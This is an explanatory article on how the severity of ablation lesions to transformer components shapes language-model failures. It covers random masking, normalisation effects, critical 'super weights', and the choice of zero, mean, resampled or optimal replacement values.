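# How the severity of an ablation changes the failures seen in neural networks

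## Ablation, severity and kinds of failure

An ablation, or lesion, is deliberate damage to part of a trained neural network. A neural network computes its output from its input using large tables of numbers, called weights, which are learned during training. To ablate a part, a researcher sets some of its weights to zero or to other values, then looks at what the network gets wrong. The severity of an ablation is the fraction of the chosen part that the researcher removes. Severity affects how badly the network fails and may also affect how it fails. For instance, a damaged language model can drift off the subject or repeat one phrase until it reaches its output limit.

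The term "ablation" and the reasoning behind it come from neuroscience. Neuroscientists damage a region of an animal's brain, or study people in whom a stroke has damaged one, and if an ability suffers, they infer that the region contributed to it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) describes ablation as the same kind of study applied to artificial networks. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu et al., 2019) argued that researchers should borrow the method because networks had become too large to explain by how single units work, a difficulty neuroscientists had faced for decades. Networks are also far easier to experiment on than brains, because researchers can choose the exact site, repeat the damage at will and restore the original weights afterwards.

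Meyes and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy, then removed single units from its first hidden layer, which had twenty units. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, with errors spread over several digits. Removing another lowered it by 11.6 points, mostly on the digit 1, and four of the twenty made little difference. One removal raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points but lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points. Removing two units together did more harm than the sum of the two separate removals. In a larger image-recognition network, they removed 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of the filters (pattern detectors) in a layer. Removing more filters generally did more harm, but the effect varied greatly with the depth of the layer.

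### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. For each position in the text it holds a list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as a code for the token at that position. The stream passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its result to the stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write one layer in essentially this way:

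$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x^{\text{new}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

(The formulas omit a step that scales each block's input to a standard size.) Each block only adds to the stream, so the stream still reaches the next layer when a block contributes nothing. This is one reason a model can still produce sentences after losing a whole block.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block has several heads working side by side, and each head has four weight matrices: query, key, value and output. For the token at position $i$, a head first computes a share $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to $i$, and then a weighted sum:

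$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that sum to one, with higher scores getting larger shares. The length of the head's internal vectors is $d_h$. The query and key matrices determine how much each position contributes, and the value and output matrices determine what it contributes. The block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs.

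The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. In current models it usually has a gated form that *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced and that *Prox* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted of its family:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(\operatorname{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\, W_{\text{down}}$$

The up matrix expands the stream's vector into a longer one, and the gate matrix produces a second vector of the same length. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two entry by entry, and the down matrix brings the result back to the size of the stream. The SiLU function, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the gate scales each entry of the up vector separately.

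### Severity as a random mask

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged these seven kinds of matrix, one matrix in one layer at a time, in five models of about a billion parameters each. They defined severity, $s$, through a random mask $M$ of ones and zeros:

$$\widetilde{W} = W \odot M, \qquad M_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-s)$$

Each weight independently keeps its value with probability $1-s$ or becomes zero with probability $s$. Zero is one of several possible replacement values. The study used severities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

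Take a matrix of two rows and four columns at $s = 0.5$, with one possible mask:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&1&3\\1&4&-2&1\end{pmatrix},\quad M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \widetilde W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1&0\\0&4&-2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input $(1, 2)$, the intact matrix gives $(4, 7, -3, 5)$ and the damaged one gives $(2, 8, -3, 0)$. The first number halves, the second grows, the third stays the same and the fourth becomes zero. The opposite mask, which keeps the weights that this one removes, gives $(2, -1, 0, 5)$. Both masks are lesions of severity 0.5 to the same matrix. The average output over all possible masks is half the intact one, $(2, 3.5, -1.5, 2.5)$, but the output for a single mask can be far from that average.

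Severity is therefore an expected fraction. With eight weights, the coin tosses remove exactly four only about 27% of the time. In a real matrix, with hundreds of thousands of weights or more, the fraction removed is very close to $s$, though the draw still determines which weights are removed.

Roll and colleagues left the surviving weights at their old values, because rescaling would amplify them. Dropout, a training technique that also zeroes numbers at random, multiplies the survivors by $1/(1-s)$ so that the output keeps its average size. In the example, this would double the surviving weights and give the output $(4, 16, -6, 0)$, and the average over all masks would return to the intact $(4, 7, -3, 5)$.

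Rescaling by $1/(1-s)$ to correct for the shrinkage would make this a different experiment. An uncorrected lesion shrinks each output number to $1-s$ of its intact value on average, and scatters it around that average. Rescaling removes the shrinkage but multiplies the variance of the scatter by $1/(1-s)^2$, which is four at $s = 0.5$ and sixteen at $s = 0.75$. At $s = 1$ the correction would divide by zero, so a rescaled series cannot end in complete removal. In the query and key matrices, the shrinkage also makes the attention scores smaller, so softmax spreads attention more evenly.

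At $s = 1$ chance plays no part. In a model without added constants (bias terms), zeroing the whole gate, up or down matrix makes the feed-forward block output zero, in the gate's case because SiLU of zero is zero. Zeroing the whole value or output matrix makes the attention block output zero. Zeroing the whole query or key matrix makes every score equal, so each head takes a plain average over the positions it can attend to. The seven targets in a layer therefore yield only three different lesions. In a control experiment on Gemma 3, a small Google model, Roll and colleagues got identical figures for completely removing the gate matrices and completely removing the up matrices. Any difference between gate, up and down lesions in the same layer has to come from partial damage.

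### Burden and profile

Two lesions can do the same amount of harm and still look quite unalike. Symptom burden is the total amount of failure, which one can count as the average number of symptoms per response. The failure profile is the list of rates at which each kind of failure occurs. Here are two invented lesions:

| Lesion | Repetition loop | Invented word | Off-topic answer | Burden per response |
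|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 15% | 0.80 |
| B | 10% | 45% | 25% | 0.80 |

Measuring only the total would not distinguish A from B. Roll and colleagues compare profiles by the straight-line distance between them, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each rate. The distance between A and B is 65 percentage points.

This distance between profiles can reflect a difference in the amount of failure alone, unless the comparison also holds the burden constant. Suppose a lesion C is A at half strength, with rates of 30%, 2.5% and 7.5%. Its failures come in the same proportions as A's, but it lies 31 points away from A.

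### The Text Aphasia Battery

To turn text into a profile, someone has to label the failures. The lesion study used the Text Aphasia Battery, named after aphasia, the impairment of language that follows brain damage. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025), in *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*, adapted it from a short clinical test for systems that handle only text. It has four subtests of five items each:

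- Connected text asks for a few sentences on a subject such as a first job.
- Word comprehension offers six words and asks, for example, which is an animal with a mane.
- Sentence comprehension asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether one cuts the grass with an axe.
- Repetition asks for an exact copy of a word or sentence.

In the 2025 version, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 19 symptoms as present or absent in the connected text, and the other subtests had right-or-wrong answers. For the 2026 lesion study, Gemini marked 21 symptoms as present or absent in the responses to all four subtests. The symptoms fall into five categories: semantic, syntactic, phonological, fluency and other. They include neologisms, which are invented words such as "blorf", and perseverations, which are phrases repeated inappropriately. These are clinical terms, but when applied to a language model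 they describe only its text.

The marks are noisy. In the 2025 validation, two or three speech-language pathologists labelled each of 82 texts. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between raters, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. When weighted towards the most common symptoms, kappa was 0.286 among the pathologists and 0.255 between Gemini and their majority view, so Gemini agreed with the pathologists about as little as they agreed with one another. Gemini's unweighted average was 0.794, but Roll and colleagues warn against using that figure because some symptoms never occurred in the sample, and Gemini got a perfect score on each of those by never reporting it.

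Comparisons with other scoring models give further reason to doubt results for single symptoms. In the 2026 study, a second Google model, Gemma 4 E2B, agreed with Gemini on 93.6% of the marks in 300 responses. But most symptoms are absent from most responses, so even careless scorers would often agree, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.455. For a scorer from the Qwen family it was 0.026, little better than chance. Roll and colleagues also had Gemma and Gemini score the same set of key-matrix and feed-forward lesions. The difference in profile was nearly the same size with both scorers, 9.9 and 9.2 percentage points, but it appeared in different symptoms. A claim that two lesions have different profiles is therefore safer than a claim about which symptoms differ.

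### Next-word probabilities and greedy decoding

Damage also shows in the model's probabilities, before there is any text to label. KL divergence measures how far the damaged model's next-word probabilities $Q$ are from the intact model's probabilities $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and large when the damaged model gives little probability to tokens that the intact model gave high probability.

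Greedy decoding generates text by always choosing the most probable next word. The same model and prompt therefore give the same text every time, which suits a controlled experiment. Roll and colleagues used it for their main results, with a limit of 80 tokens per response. But a lesion with a larger KL divergence does not necessarily change the text more. Suppose the intact model gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A lesion that changes these to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 has a KL divergence of 0.022 (with natural logarithms), and greedy decoding now picks a different word. A lesion that changes them to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.109, about five times as large, but the choice stays the same.

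Greedy decoding also encourages repetition loops. A phrase that has just appeared often becomes more likely to come next, and once it is the most likely continuation, greedy decoding picks it every time. Random sampling would sometimes pick another word and break the loop. When Roll and colleagues varied the decoding settings for gate lesions in Gemma 3, the loops clustered at the settings closest to greedy decoding and vanished under moderately random sampling with a penalty on repeated words. On connected text, symptoms in the "other" category (loops, stock phrases and off-topic answers) had an average rate of 32.3% in intact models and 33.4% in lesioned ones, so a count of loops is weak evidence of a lesion's effect unless it is compared with the intact model's count.

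### What was damaged, or how much

Suppose a researcher zeroes half of a key matrix in one experiment and half of a gate matrix in another. If the first model repeats itself and the second invents words, the failures could differ because of which matrix the researcher damaged or because of how severe the damage was.

The gate and key lesions may cause different failures because the two matrices have different functions, or because the lesions did different amounts of damage even though $s$ was the same. In the first thirteen layers of Gemma 3, the gate matrices hold 103.5 million weights and the key matrices 3.8 million, so the same severity removes about 27 times as many weights from the gates. If only the amount of damage matters, some severity of the key lesion should reproduce the gate lesion's profile, whereas none will if the component matters. Both explanations may be partly true,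 since a single component's profile can change as severity rises, and two components may then fail alike at one severity and differently at another.

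## The fraction removed is not the disturbance caused

Two lesions of equal severity remove the same fraction of their targets, but one may disturb the network far more than the other. Even within a single matrix, the disturbance is not proportional to the fraction removed. It also depends on the size of the matrix and how the network uses the matrix's output. In some models, a single weight matters more than thousands of others combined.

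### One output of a masked matrix

Each output number of a weight matrix is a sum of products, each a weight times an input number. Call the products $t_1, \dots, t_n$, so that the intact output is $y = \sum_j t_j$. A random mask of severity $s$ keeps each product with probability $1-s$. The damaged output $\tilde y$ then has this mean and variance over all possible masks:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde y] = (1-s)\,y, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[\tilde y] = s(1-s)\sum_j t_j^2$$

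The mean is as stated because each product is kept with probability $1-s$. For the variance, a coin toss that gives 1 with probability $1-s$ and 0 otherwise has variance $s(1-s)$. Multiplying the toss by $t_j$ multiplies its variance by $t_j^2$, and the variances of independent tosses add. *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect* (Wan, Zeiler and colleagues, 2013) gives the same two formulas for a training method that zeroes random weights.

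In the two-row example matrix, the second output was 7, the sum of −1 and 8. At $s = 0.5$, the four equally likely results are 7, 8, −1 and 0. Their average is 3.5, half of 7, and their variance is 16.25, which is $0.25 \times (1 + 64)$.

The expected squared distance from the intact output combines the shrinkage with the distortion, the scatter that depends on which weights happened to go:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde y - y)^2\big] = s^2 y^2 + s(1-s)\sum_j t_j^2$$

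How fast this grows with $s$ depends on how much the products cancel. If their signs are mixed as if at random, $y^2$ is on average equal to $\sum_j t_j^2$, and the right-hand side becomes $s\sum_j t_j^2$. The typical deviation (the root of the mean square) is then $\sqrt{s}$ times that of full removal, so removing a quarter of the weights already moves the output half as far as removing all of them. In units of the typical intact output:

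| Severity | Signal left, $1-s$ | Distortion, $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$ | Total deviation, $\sqrt{s}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Although the four severities are evenly spaced, removing the first quarter of the weights causes half of the total deviation, and removing the last quarter causes about an eighth. The ratio of remaining signal to distortion also falls, from 1.7 at a severity of 0.25 to about 0.6 at 0.75. At 1, both are zero. Partial removal replaces a contribution with a distorted one, whereas complete removal leaves nothing in its place. This may be one reason why text generated at 75% and at 100% can fail in different ways.

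The square root depends on the assumption about signs. If all the products have the same sign and similar sizes, the distortion nearly averages out and the deviation is close to $s$, so removing 25% of the weights does about 25% of the damage. If the products cancel heavily, a partial lesion can do more damage than a complete one. For example, if an output of 1 is the sum of 10 and −9, removing both products changes it by 1, but removing only one changes it by 10 or 9. Because the products depend on the inputs, the same lesion to the same matrix can be mild for one prompt and severe for another.

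### A fixed mask repeats its errors

The variance describes the spread across the masks a researcher could have drawn. The chosen mask stays fixed while the model processes and generates text, so the damaged matrix is $(1-s)W$ plus a fixed matrix of errors. The same input always gets the same error. DropConnect instead draws a new mask for each training example, which Wan and colleagues point out is not equivalent to training with a fixed sparse matrix.

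Attention averages over positions, so independent noise at each position would partly cancel. The errors from a masked value matrix do not cancel in this way, because every position passes through the same wrong weights. A fixed error could also contribute to repetition, because if it makes a word too likely at one step, it may do so again at the next.

A result at partial severity also depends partly on which mask was drawn. Roll and colleagues used one mask per condition in their main experiment, then tested the effect of the draw with 75% lesions in Gemma 3. On surface features such as text length and repetition, two masks on the same component produced texts almost as far apart (2.42 in standardised units) as a key lesion and a feed-forward lesion did (2.51). On symptom profiles, which they checked in two layers with three masks each, the distance was 13.5 percentage points between masks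 on the same component and 17.3 between components. The components still differed somewhat, but a single pair of partial lesions would not be enough to show it.

### Masked keys and renormalisation

The attention block's result depends linearly on both the value and output matrices, so lesioning either one shrinks and distorts the result as in the table. A value lesion leaves the output matrix intact, so each head's error stays within the directions that the head normally writes to in the residual stream, whereas an output lesion changes those directions.

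Query and key lesions affect attention through softmax. If a head gives three positions scores of 4, 2 and 0, softmax turns them into attention shares of 87%, 12% and 2%. Shrinkage alone flattens these shares. At $s = 0.5$ it halves the scores, and the shares become 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.75 they are 51%, 31% and 19%, and at 1 each position gets a third. The distortion also adds errors to the scores.

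Many recent models rescale their queries and keys before computing the scores, and this changes the effect of the lesion. The usual method is RMSNorm, which *SwiftQK* (2026) writes for a vector $x$ of length $H$ as

$$\operatorname{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j} x_j^2 + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ is a learned scale for each entry and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Halving every entry of $x$ also halves the denominator, so the result barely changes. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) notes that the closely related $\ell_2$ normalisation makes all positive rescalings of a vector indistinguishable.

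RMSNorm would therefore undo a lesion that only shrank the keys. A random mask also distorts them, and RMSNorm rescales the signal and the distortion equally. With products of mixed sign, a masked key has about $\sqrt{1-s}$ of its intact length, so the normalisation multiplies both parts by $1/\sqrt{1-s}$. At $s = 0.75$ this doubles the signal from 0.25 to 0.50 and the distortion from 0.43 to 0.87. Attention then stays sharper than it would without the normalisation, but more of it goes to the wrong positions. At $s = 1$ the keys are zero, RMSNorm leaves them at zero, and attention becomes uniform. Removing the last few weights can thus make a large difference, because just before complete removal the normalised keys still have full length but are almost entirely distortion.

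Roll and colleagues lesioned models of both kinds, from three families: Meta's Llama 3.2, Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes RMSNorm on the queries and keys of OLMo 2. Gemma 3 has the same kind of step, but Llama 3.2 does not. A key lesion of severity 0.75 mainly flattens attention in Llama, but does more to misdirect it in Gemma and OLMo. If the lesion targets a single head, its effect also depends on how the model computes the scaling factor for normalisation. Some models compute one factor per head, which cancels the shrinkage of that head's keys. Others compute one factor for all the heads in a layer, and the intact heads keep it close to its old value, so most of the shrinkage remains.

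OLMo 2 also applies RMSNorm to the result of each attention and feed-forward block before adding it to the stream, as does Gemma 3. The same reasoning then covers value, output, up and down lesions. If one ignores the learned scale $\gamma$, the block's contribution to the stream changes roughly like this:

| Severity | Signal left | Distortion | Total deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
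| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

By this estimate, a 75% lesion moves the block's contribution as far as complete removal does, and a 90% lesion moves it about 17% further, so a more severe lesion may not cause more disturbance at the upper end of the scale. These figures come from the algebra and its assumption about signs, and nobody appears to have measured them in these models.

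### Partial damage to the gate

In the feed-forward block, a masked up matrix shrinks and distorts the expanded vector, but the intact gate still suppresses the entries that it would normally suppress. A masked gate matrix can fail to suppress them. If the intact gate value for some entry is −4, SiLU turns it into −0.07, and the entry is almost shut. A 75% lesion shrinks the −4 to −1 on average, and SiLU of −1 is −0.27, nearly four times as large. Distortion can also push the value above zero and open the entry properly. Complete removal sets it to zero. So a partly damaged gate can let through numbers that both the intact model and the fully lesioned one would block. (Gemma 3 uses a similar function called GELU, for which the same holds.)

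### Seven targets, three complete lesions

These differences between neighbouring matrices vanish at $s = 1$, where only three distinct lesions remain: query or key, value or output, and gate, up or down. The equivalence is algebraic, and bias terms can break it. If the queries have a bias, zeroing the query matrix leaves a constant query that still matches some keys better than others, so attention stays uneven and depends on the text. If the values have a bias, zeroing the value matrix leaves the attention block with a constant output, while zeroing the output matrix leaves no output. Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 have no biases in these matrices. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which Roll and colleagues used for some additional checks, have them in the queries, keys and values.

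In the control experiment on Gemma 3, the gate and up lesions produced matching figures, which fits the derivation. With either lesion, 90% of responses showed at least one symptom and the mean response length was 1.0. At 75%, however, the mean lengths were 22.1 for the gate and 40.7 for the up matrices. The match is fairly weak evidence for the equivalence, because a mean length of 1.0 means that the text had collapsed to almost nothing, and two quite different lesions could then produce the same figures. The experiment also gives no figures for the down matrices.

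A milder lesion would be a better test. Under greedy decoding, completely removing one layer's gate, up or down matrix should produce identical text whichever of the three is removed. Researchers could use this to check their code and scoring, since any difference between the three would have to come from a mistake or noise.

The equivalence also affects how to read averages over components. Roll and colleagues found a distance of 3.73 percentage points between the average attention profile and the average feed-forward profile across all severities, and 8.05 points at complete removal. The second figure is cleaner because it does not depend on chance in the masks. But it compares two attention lesions, each counted twice, with one feed-forward lesion counted three times, so it gives no evidence about seven separate parts. They also report that down lesions caused the most symptoms of any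 feed-forward target. If the equivalence holds, that excess comes entirely from the partial lesions.

### Measured differences between components

The key matrices of Gemma 3 are much smaller than the gate matrices because several query heads share one set of keys. Even the mildest gate lesion in the study, at 25%, removes almost seven times as many weights as the entire key matrix in the same layer contains.

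But the number of weights zeroed is also a poor guide to the disturbance. When Roll and colleagues zeroed all 3.8 million key weights in the first thirteen layers, the mean response length fell from 27.4 to 2.9. Zeroing 3.8 million weights at random left it at 27.3. Even zeroing 103.5 million weights at random, the number of gate weights in those layers, did not shorten the responses.

In Gemma 3, the largest shift in the residual stream, the model's internal state, was about twice as large after feed-forward lesions as after key lesions, a far smaller gap than the one in the number of weights removed. In a Qwen model with three billion parameters, the ratio was about ten. The ratio also varied with the measure used. Similarity between intact and damaged internal states, where 1 means no change, fell to 0.933 after feed-forward lesions and 0.976 after key lesions, so the feed-forward lesions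 caused a little under three times the change. The states' rank, roughly the number of independent directions they use, fell about four times as much after feed-forward lesions as after key lesions.

By all of these measures, a feed-forward lesion disturbs the network more than a key lesion does, but how much more depends on the measure. A severity for one component therefore cannot be converted into an equivalent severity for another without specifying which kind of disturbance to match.

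The position of a lesion in the network also matters. In the same study, lesions more than about 70% of the way through the layers caused almost no symptoms. These lesions removed the same fraction as those in the early layers, but fewer layers remained after them to process the altered stream.

### Single weights that wreck a model

The square-root rule assumes that an output is the sum of many products of modest size. Sometimes one product dominates, and then the fraction removed barely predicts the damage.

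In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, an early Meta model with about seven billion weights. The weight sits in the down matrix of an early layer, among roughly 45 million others, so the severity of the lesion was about 0.00000002. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.7 to 1,211 on Wikipedia articles. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights in the model left accuracy at 69.2% and perplexity at 6.1.

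Some of those 7,000 weights were larger than the critical one, so size alone cannot explain its effect. The critical weight differs from them because it multiplies an unusually large value, which that layer's gate and up matrices together produce in one entry. The result is an enormous value in one entry of the residual stream, which carries it through all the later layers at the same position whatever the prompt. Removing the weight reduced that value by 75%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the value by hand, accuracy recovered to about 50%, so the value accounts for less than half of the loss.

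Removing the weight also made the model tend to produce function words and punctuation, much as some models do after complete gate lesions that remove millions of weights. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the weight, its most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%. Over 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled and that of a comma rose about tenfold.

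Later work has found such weights in some models and not in others. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed between one and six weights in each of five models, at positions published by Yu and colleagues, and perplexity rose at least several hundredfold in every model. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.6 to 42,024, while accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Choosing the most probable of four fixed answers is evidently much easier for a damaged model than predicting running text, so the apparent size of a disturbance depends on the test as well.

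In five other models, including Llama 3.2 1B, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights of the down matrices and saw practically no effect. They conclude that critical weights are not universal, but their evidence is incomplete. They selected weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues had searched for unusually large activations, so a smaller weight could still be critical in those five models.

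Whole neurons can be critical too. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) covers 21 models and reports that masking three neurons made a 72-billion-parameter model collapse. The decline was abrupt. In mixture-of-experts models, the feed-forward block consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing a few particular experts made Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 repeat themselves and lose their ability to reason.

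Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for single critical weights inside the experts of several such models. Zeroing the candidates made only a Qwen3 model incoherent, and its three critical weights lay in the same experts that the earlier work had identified. Wesel suggests that training spread computation more evenly across the experts in the other models, but did not test this. The tests were small, and the damaged Qwen3 model still answered multiple-choice questions better than chance. With the same three weights zeroed, it often ended its reply immediately at ordinary decoding settings, but produced gibberish when Wesel made the sampling much more random.

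When a mask removes weights at random, the damage can depend on whether it removes a critical weight. At a severity of 0.25, there is a one-in-four chance that the mask removes a given critical weight, which could ruin the model. The code that Roll and colleagues released draws a separate mask for each severity, so there is a one-in-eight chance that the 25% mask removes a particular weight and the 50% mask keeps it. If that weight is critical, the milder lesion would do far more harm.

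## What is put in place of the removed part

Researchers who lesion a network must choose a replacement value as well as a severity, because the rest of the network still computes with whatever replaces the removed part. Most of the lesions described so far used zero. Researchers also use averages, values from other prompts, and noise, and this choice can matter more than the fraction removed. In one experiment, described below, cutting the same connections left a small model with 96% accuracy or less than 1%, depending on the replacement.

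### Zeros, means, borrowed values and noise

Researchers replace either weights or activations, which are the numbers a component produces on a given prompt. There are five common kinds of replacement:

- Zero ablation sets the weight or activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to an average, usually over a reference set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses the activation that the same component produced on another prompt, often one that lacks the clue needed for the task.
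- A noise lesion keeps the old value but adds a random error to it.
- A re-initialisation lesion replaces trained weights with fresh random numbers like those that training starts from.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the trade-offs among zero, mean and resampling ablation. Zero may be far from anything the component normally produces. The mean is usually closer, but it can also be a value the component never produces. For example, if the activations are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is at the centre. Resampling uses a value the component does produce, but it requires a suitable second prompt.

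A normal value can still be a long way from the one it replaces. Suppose an activation has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$ across prompts. The expected squared distance between the intact value and its replacement is then:

$$\text{mean: } \tau^2, \qquad \text{resample from an unrelated prompt: } 2\tau^2, \qquad \text{zero: } \tau^2 + \mu^2$$

Suppose the removed activation has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The mean is the constant closest to the original values, measured by root-mean-square distance. A resampled value is $\sqrt{2}$ times as far away because it varies too. Zero is as close as the mean if $\mu = 0$, but further away than a resampled value if $|\mu| > \tau$. With $\mu = 3$ and $\tau = 1$, the distances are 1 for the mean, 1.4 for resampling and 3.2 for zero.

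### States the network never met in training

A network learns to handle the internal states its training text produces. Ablation creates other states, and the network may fail because they are unfamiliar, regardless of what the removed part did. Roll and colleagues acknowledge this objection and credit it to Peter Hase, Harry Xie and Mohit Bansal, who raised it in 2021 against methods that explain a prediction by removing parts of the input.

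Suppose a component outputs 5 on every prompt. It carries no information about the prompt, but the later layers were trained with the 5 always in their input. Zeroing the component could therefore ruin the model's output, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the component computes something the task requires. Mean ablation would leave the 5 in place, so the model's output would not change.

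But mean ablation can make a component look less important than it is, because it removes only the part of the component's output that varies between prompts. The critical weight in Llama-7B helps to produce an enormous value that is much the same whatever the prompt. Replacing that value with its mean would change very little, so the test would miss something the model cannot do without. Zeroing also removes the part that stays the same, so it tests whether the network needs the component at all.

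Resampling only partly answers the objection. Each borrowed value is normal, but the rest of the network is still processing the original prompt, and the combination may never occur in ordinary use.

The objection matters for severity because a new kind of failure at a higher severity could come from stranger internal states instead of a further loss of function. The strangest states do not always occur at the highest severity, as the partly masked gate shows. Roll and colleagues respond by treating a lesion's failure profile as a stress test of the model, without inferring from it what the component normally does. This reading is safe, but it gives up the inference that most researchers run ablations to make.

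Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, offer another reply: choose the constant that does the least harm. Optimal ablation fixes the component's activation at

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{loss of the model with the component held at } c\,\big]$$

where the loss measures the model's error on the task and the average runs over prompts. Zero and the mean are both among the candidates for $c$, so on the same prompts neither can do less harm than $a^{*}$. If the model still fails with the best constant, a badly chosen constant cannot be the reason.

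Searching for the best constant removes one source of unfamiliar states but not all of them, because holding any varying activation constant is itself unusual. The best constant also depends on the task and the prompts. If 60% of the correct answers are "true", for instance, the search may produce a constant that pushes the model towards "true". The remaining loss then measures how much worse the model does than with a good default guess.

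### A dose for each prompt

The same constant replacement can be mild on one prompt and drastic on another. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) give a way to measure this difference when a task has two opposite answers. They asked four models of seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they ablated the one or two neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer.

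Let a neuron's activation be $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its opposite. The midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$, and the contrast is $D = a' - a$. If a researcher clamps the neuron, meaning that they hold its activation at a value $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{D}$$

Clamping the neuron to its own value, $v = a$, gives $m - a = D/2$ and so a dose of +1, which is the intact state. Clamping to the midpoint gives a dose of 0, and the neuron no longer distinguishes the two prompts. Clamping to $a'$ gives −1, which inverts the signal. A dose below −1 inverts the signal by more than the natural contrast, and a dose above +1 amplifies the original signal.

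A zero clamp has dose $2m/D$, which can differ greatly between prompts. Here are invented activations of one neuron on two pairs:

| | $a$ | $a'$ | $m$ | $D$ | Dose of zero clamp | Dose of mean clamp ($v = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 3 | −1 | 1 | −4 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Second pair | 4 | 2 | 3 | −2 | −3 | −1 |

Zeroing the neuron reverses its signal on both prompts, at half its original strength on the first and three times its original strength on the second. For the opposite prompt of each pair, $a$ and $a'$ swap, so $D$ changes sign and the doses become +0.5 and +3. At a dose of +3, zeroing the neuron triples the signal that the researcher meant to remove.

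The mean clamp is better only on average. The mean of the four activations is 2, and clamping to it gives the four prompts doses of +0.5, −0.5, −1 and +1. These doses average to zero, but none is zero. One prompt stays intact and another is fully inverted. Ahmad and colleagues found mean-clamp doses with magnitudes up to 5.1, because the divisor is small when a pair's contrast is small. With resampling from an equal mix of true and false statements, the dose is about +1 or about −1 with equal probability. That would give a variance of about 1, but the measured variances were higher, ranging from 1.35 to 2.48.

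The formula also covers partial lesions. If a lesion of severity $s$ shrinks the activation to $(1-s)a$, as a random mask on the up matrix does on average, the dose is $1 + 2sa/D$. For the two prompts above:

| Severity | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1 |
| 0.25 | +0.63 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | −1 |
| 0.75 | −0.13 | −2 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −3 |

A severity of 0.25 removes about a third of the signal on the first prompt and all of it on the second. At 0.5, the neuron still points weakly to the right answer on the first prompt but fully to the wrong one on the second. The researcher sets the fraction, but its effect on each prompt depends on the activations. A failure rate averaged over prompts therefore mixes cases where the signal is weakened, absent or inverted, and the mixture changes as $s$ rises. This could shift the failure profile even if a given amount of signal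 loss always produced the same kind of failure.

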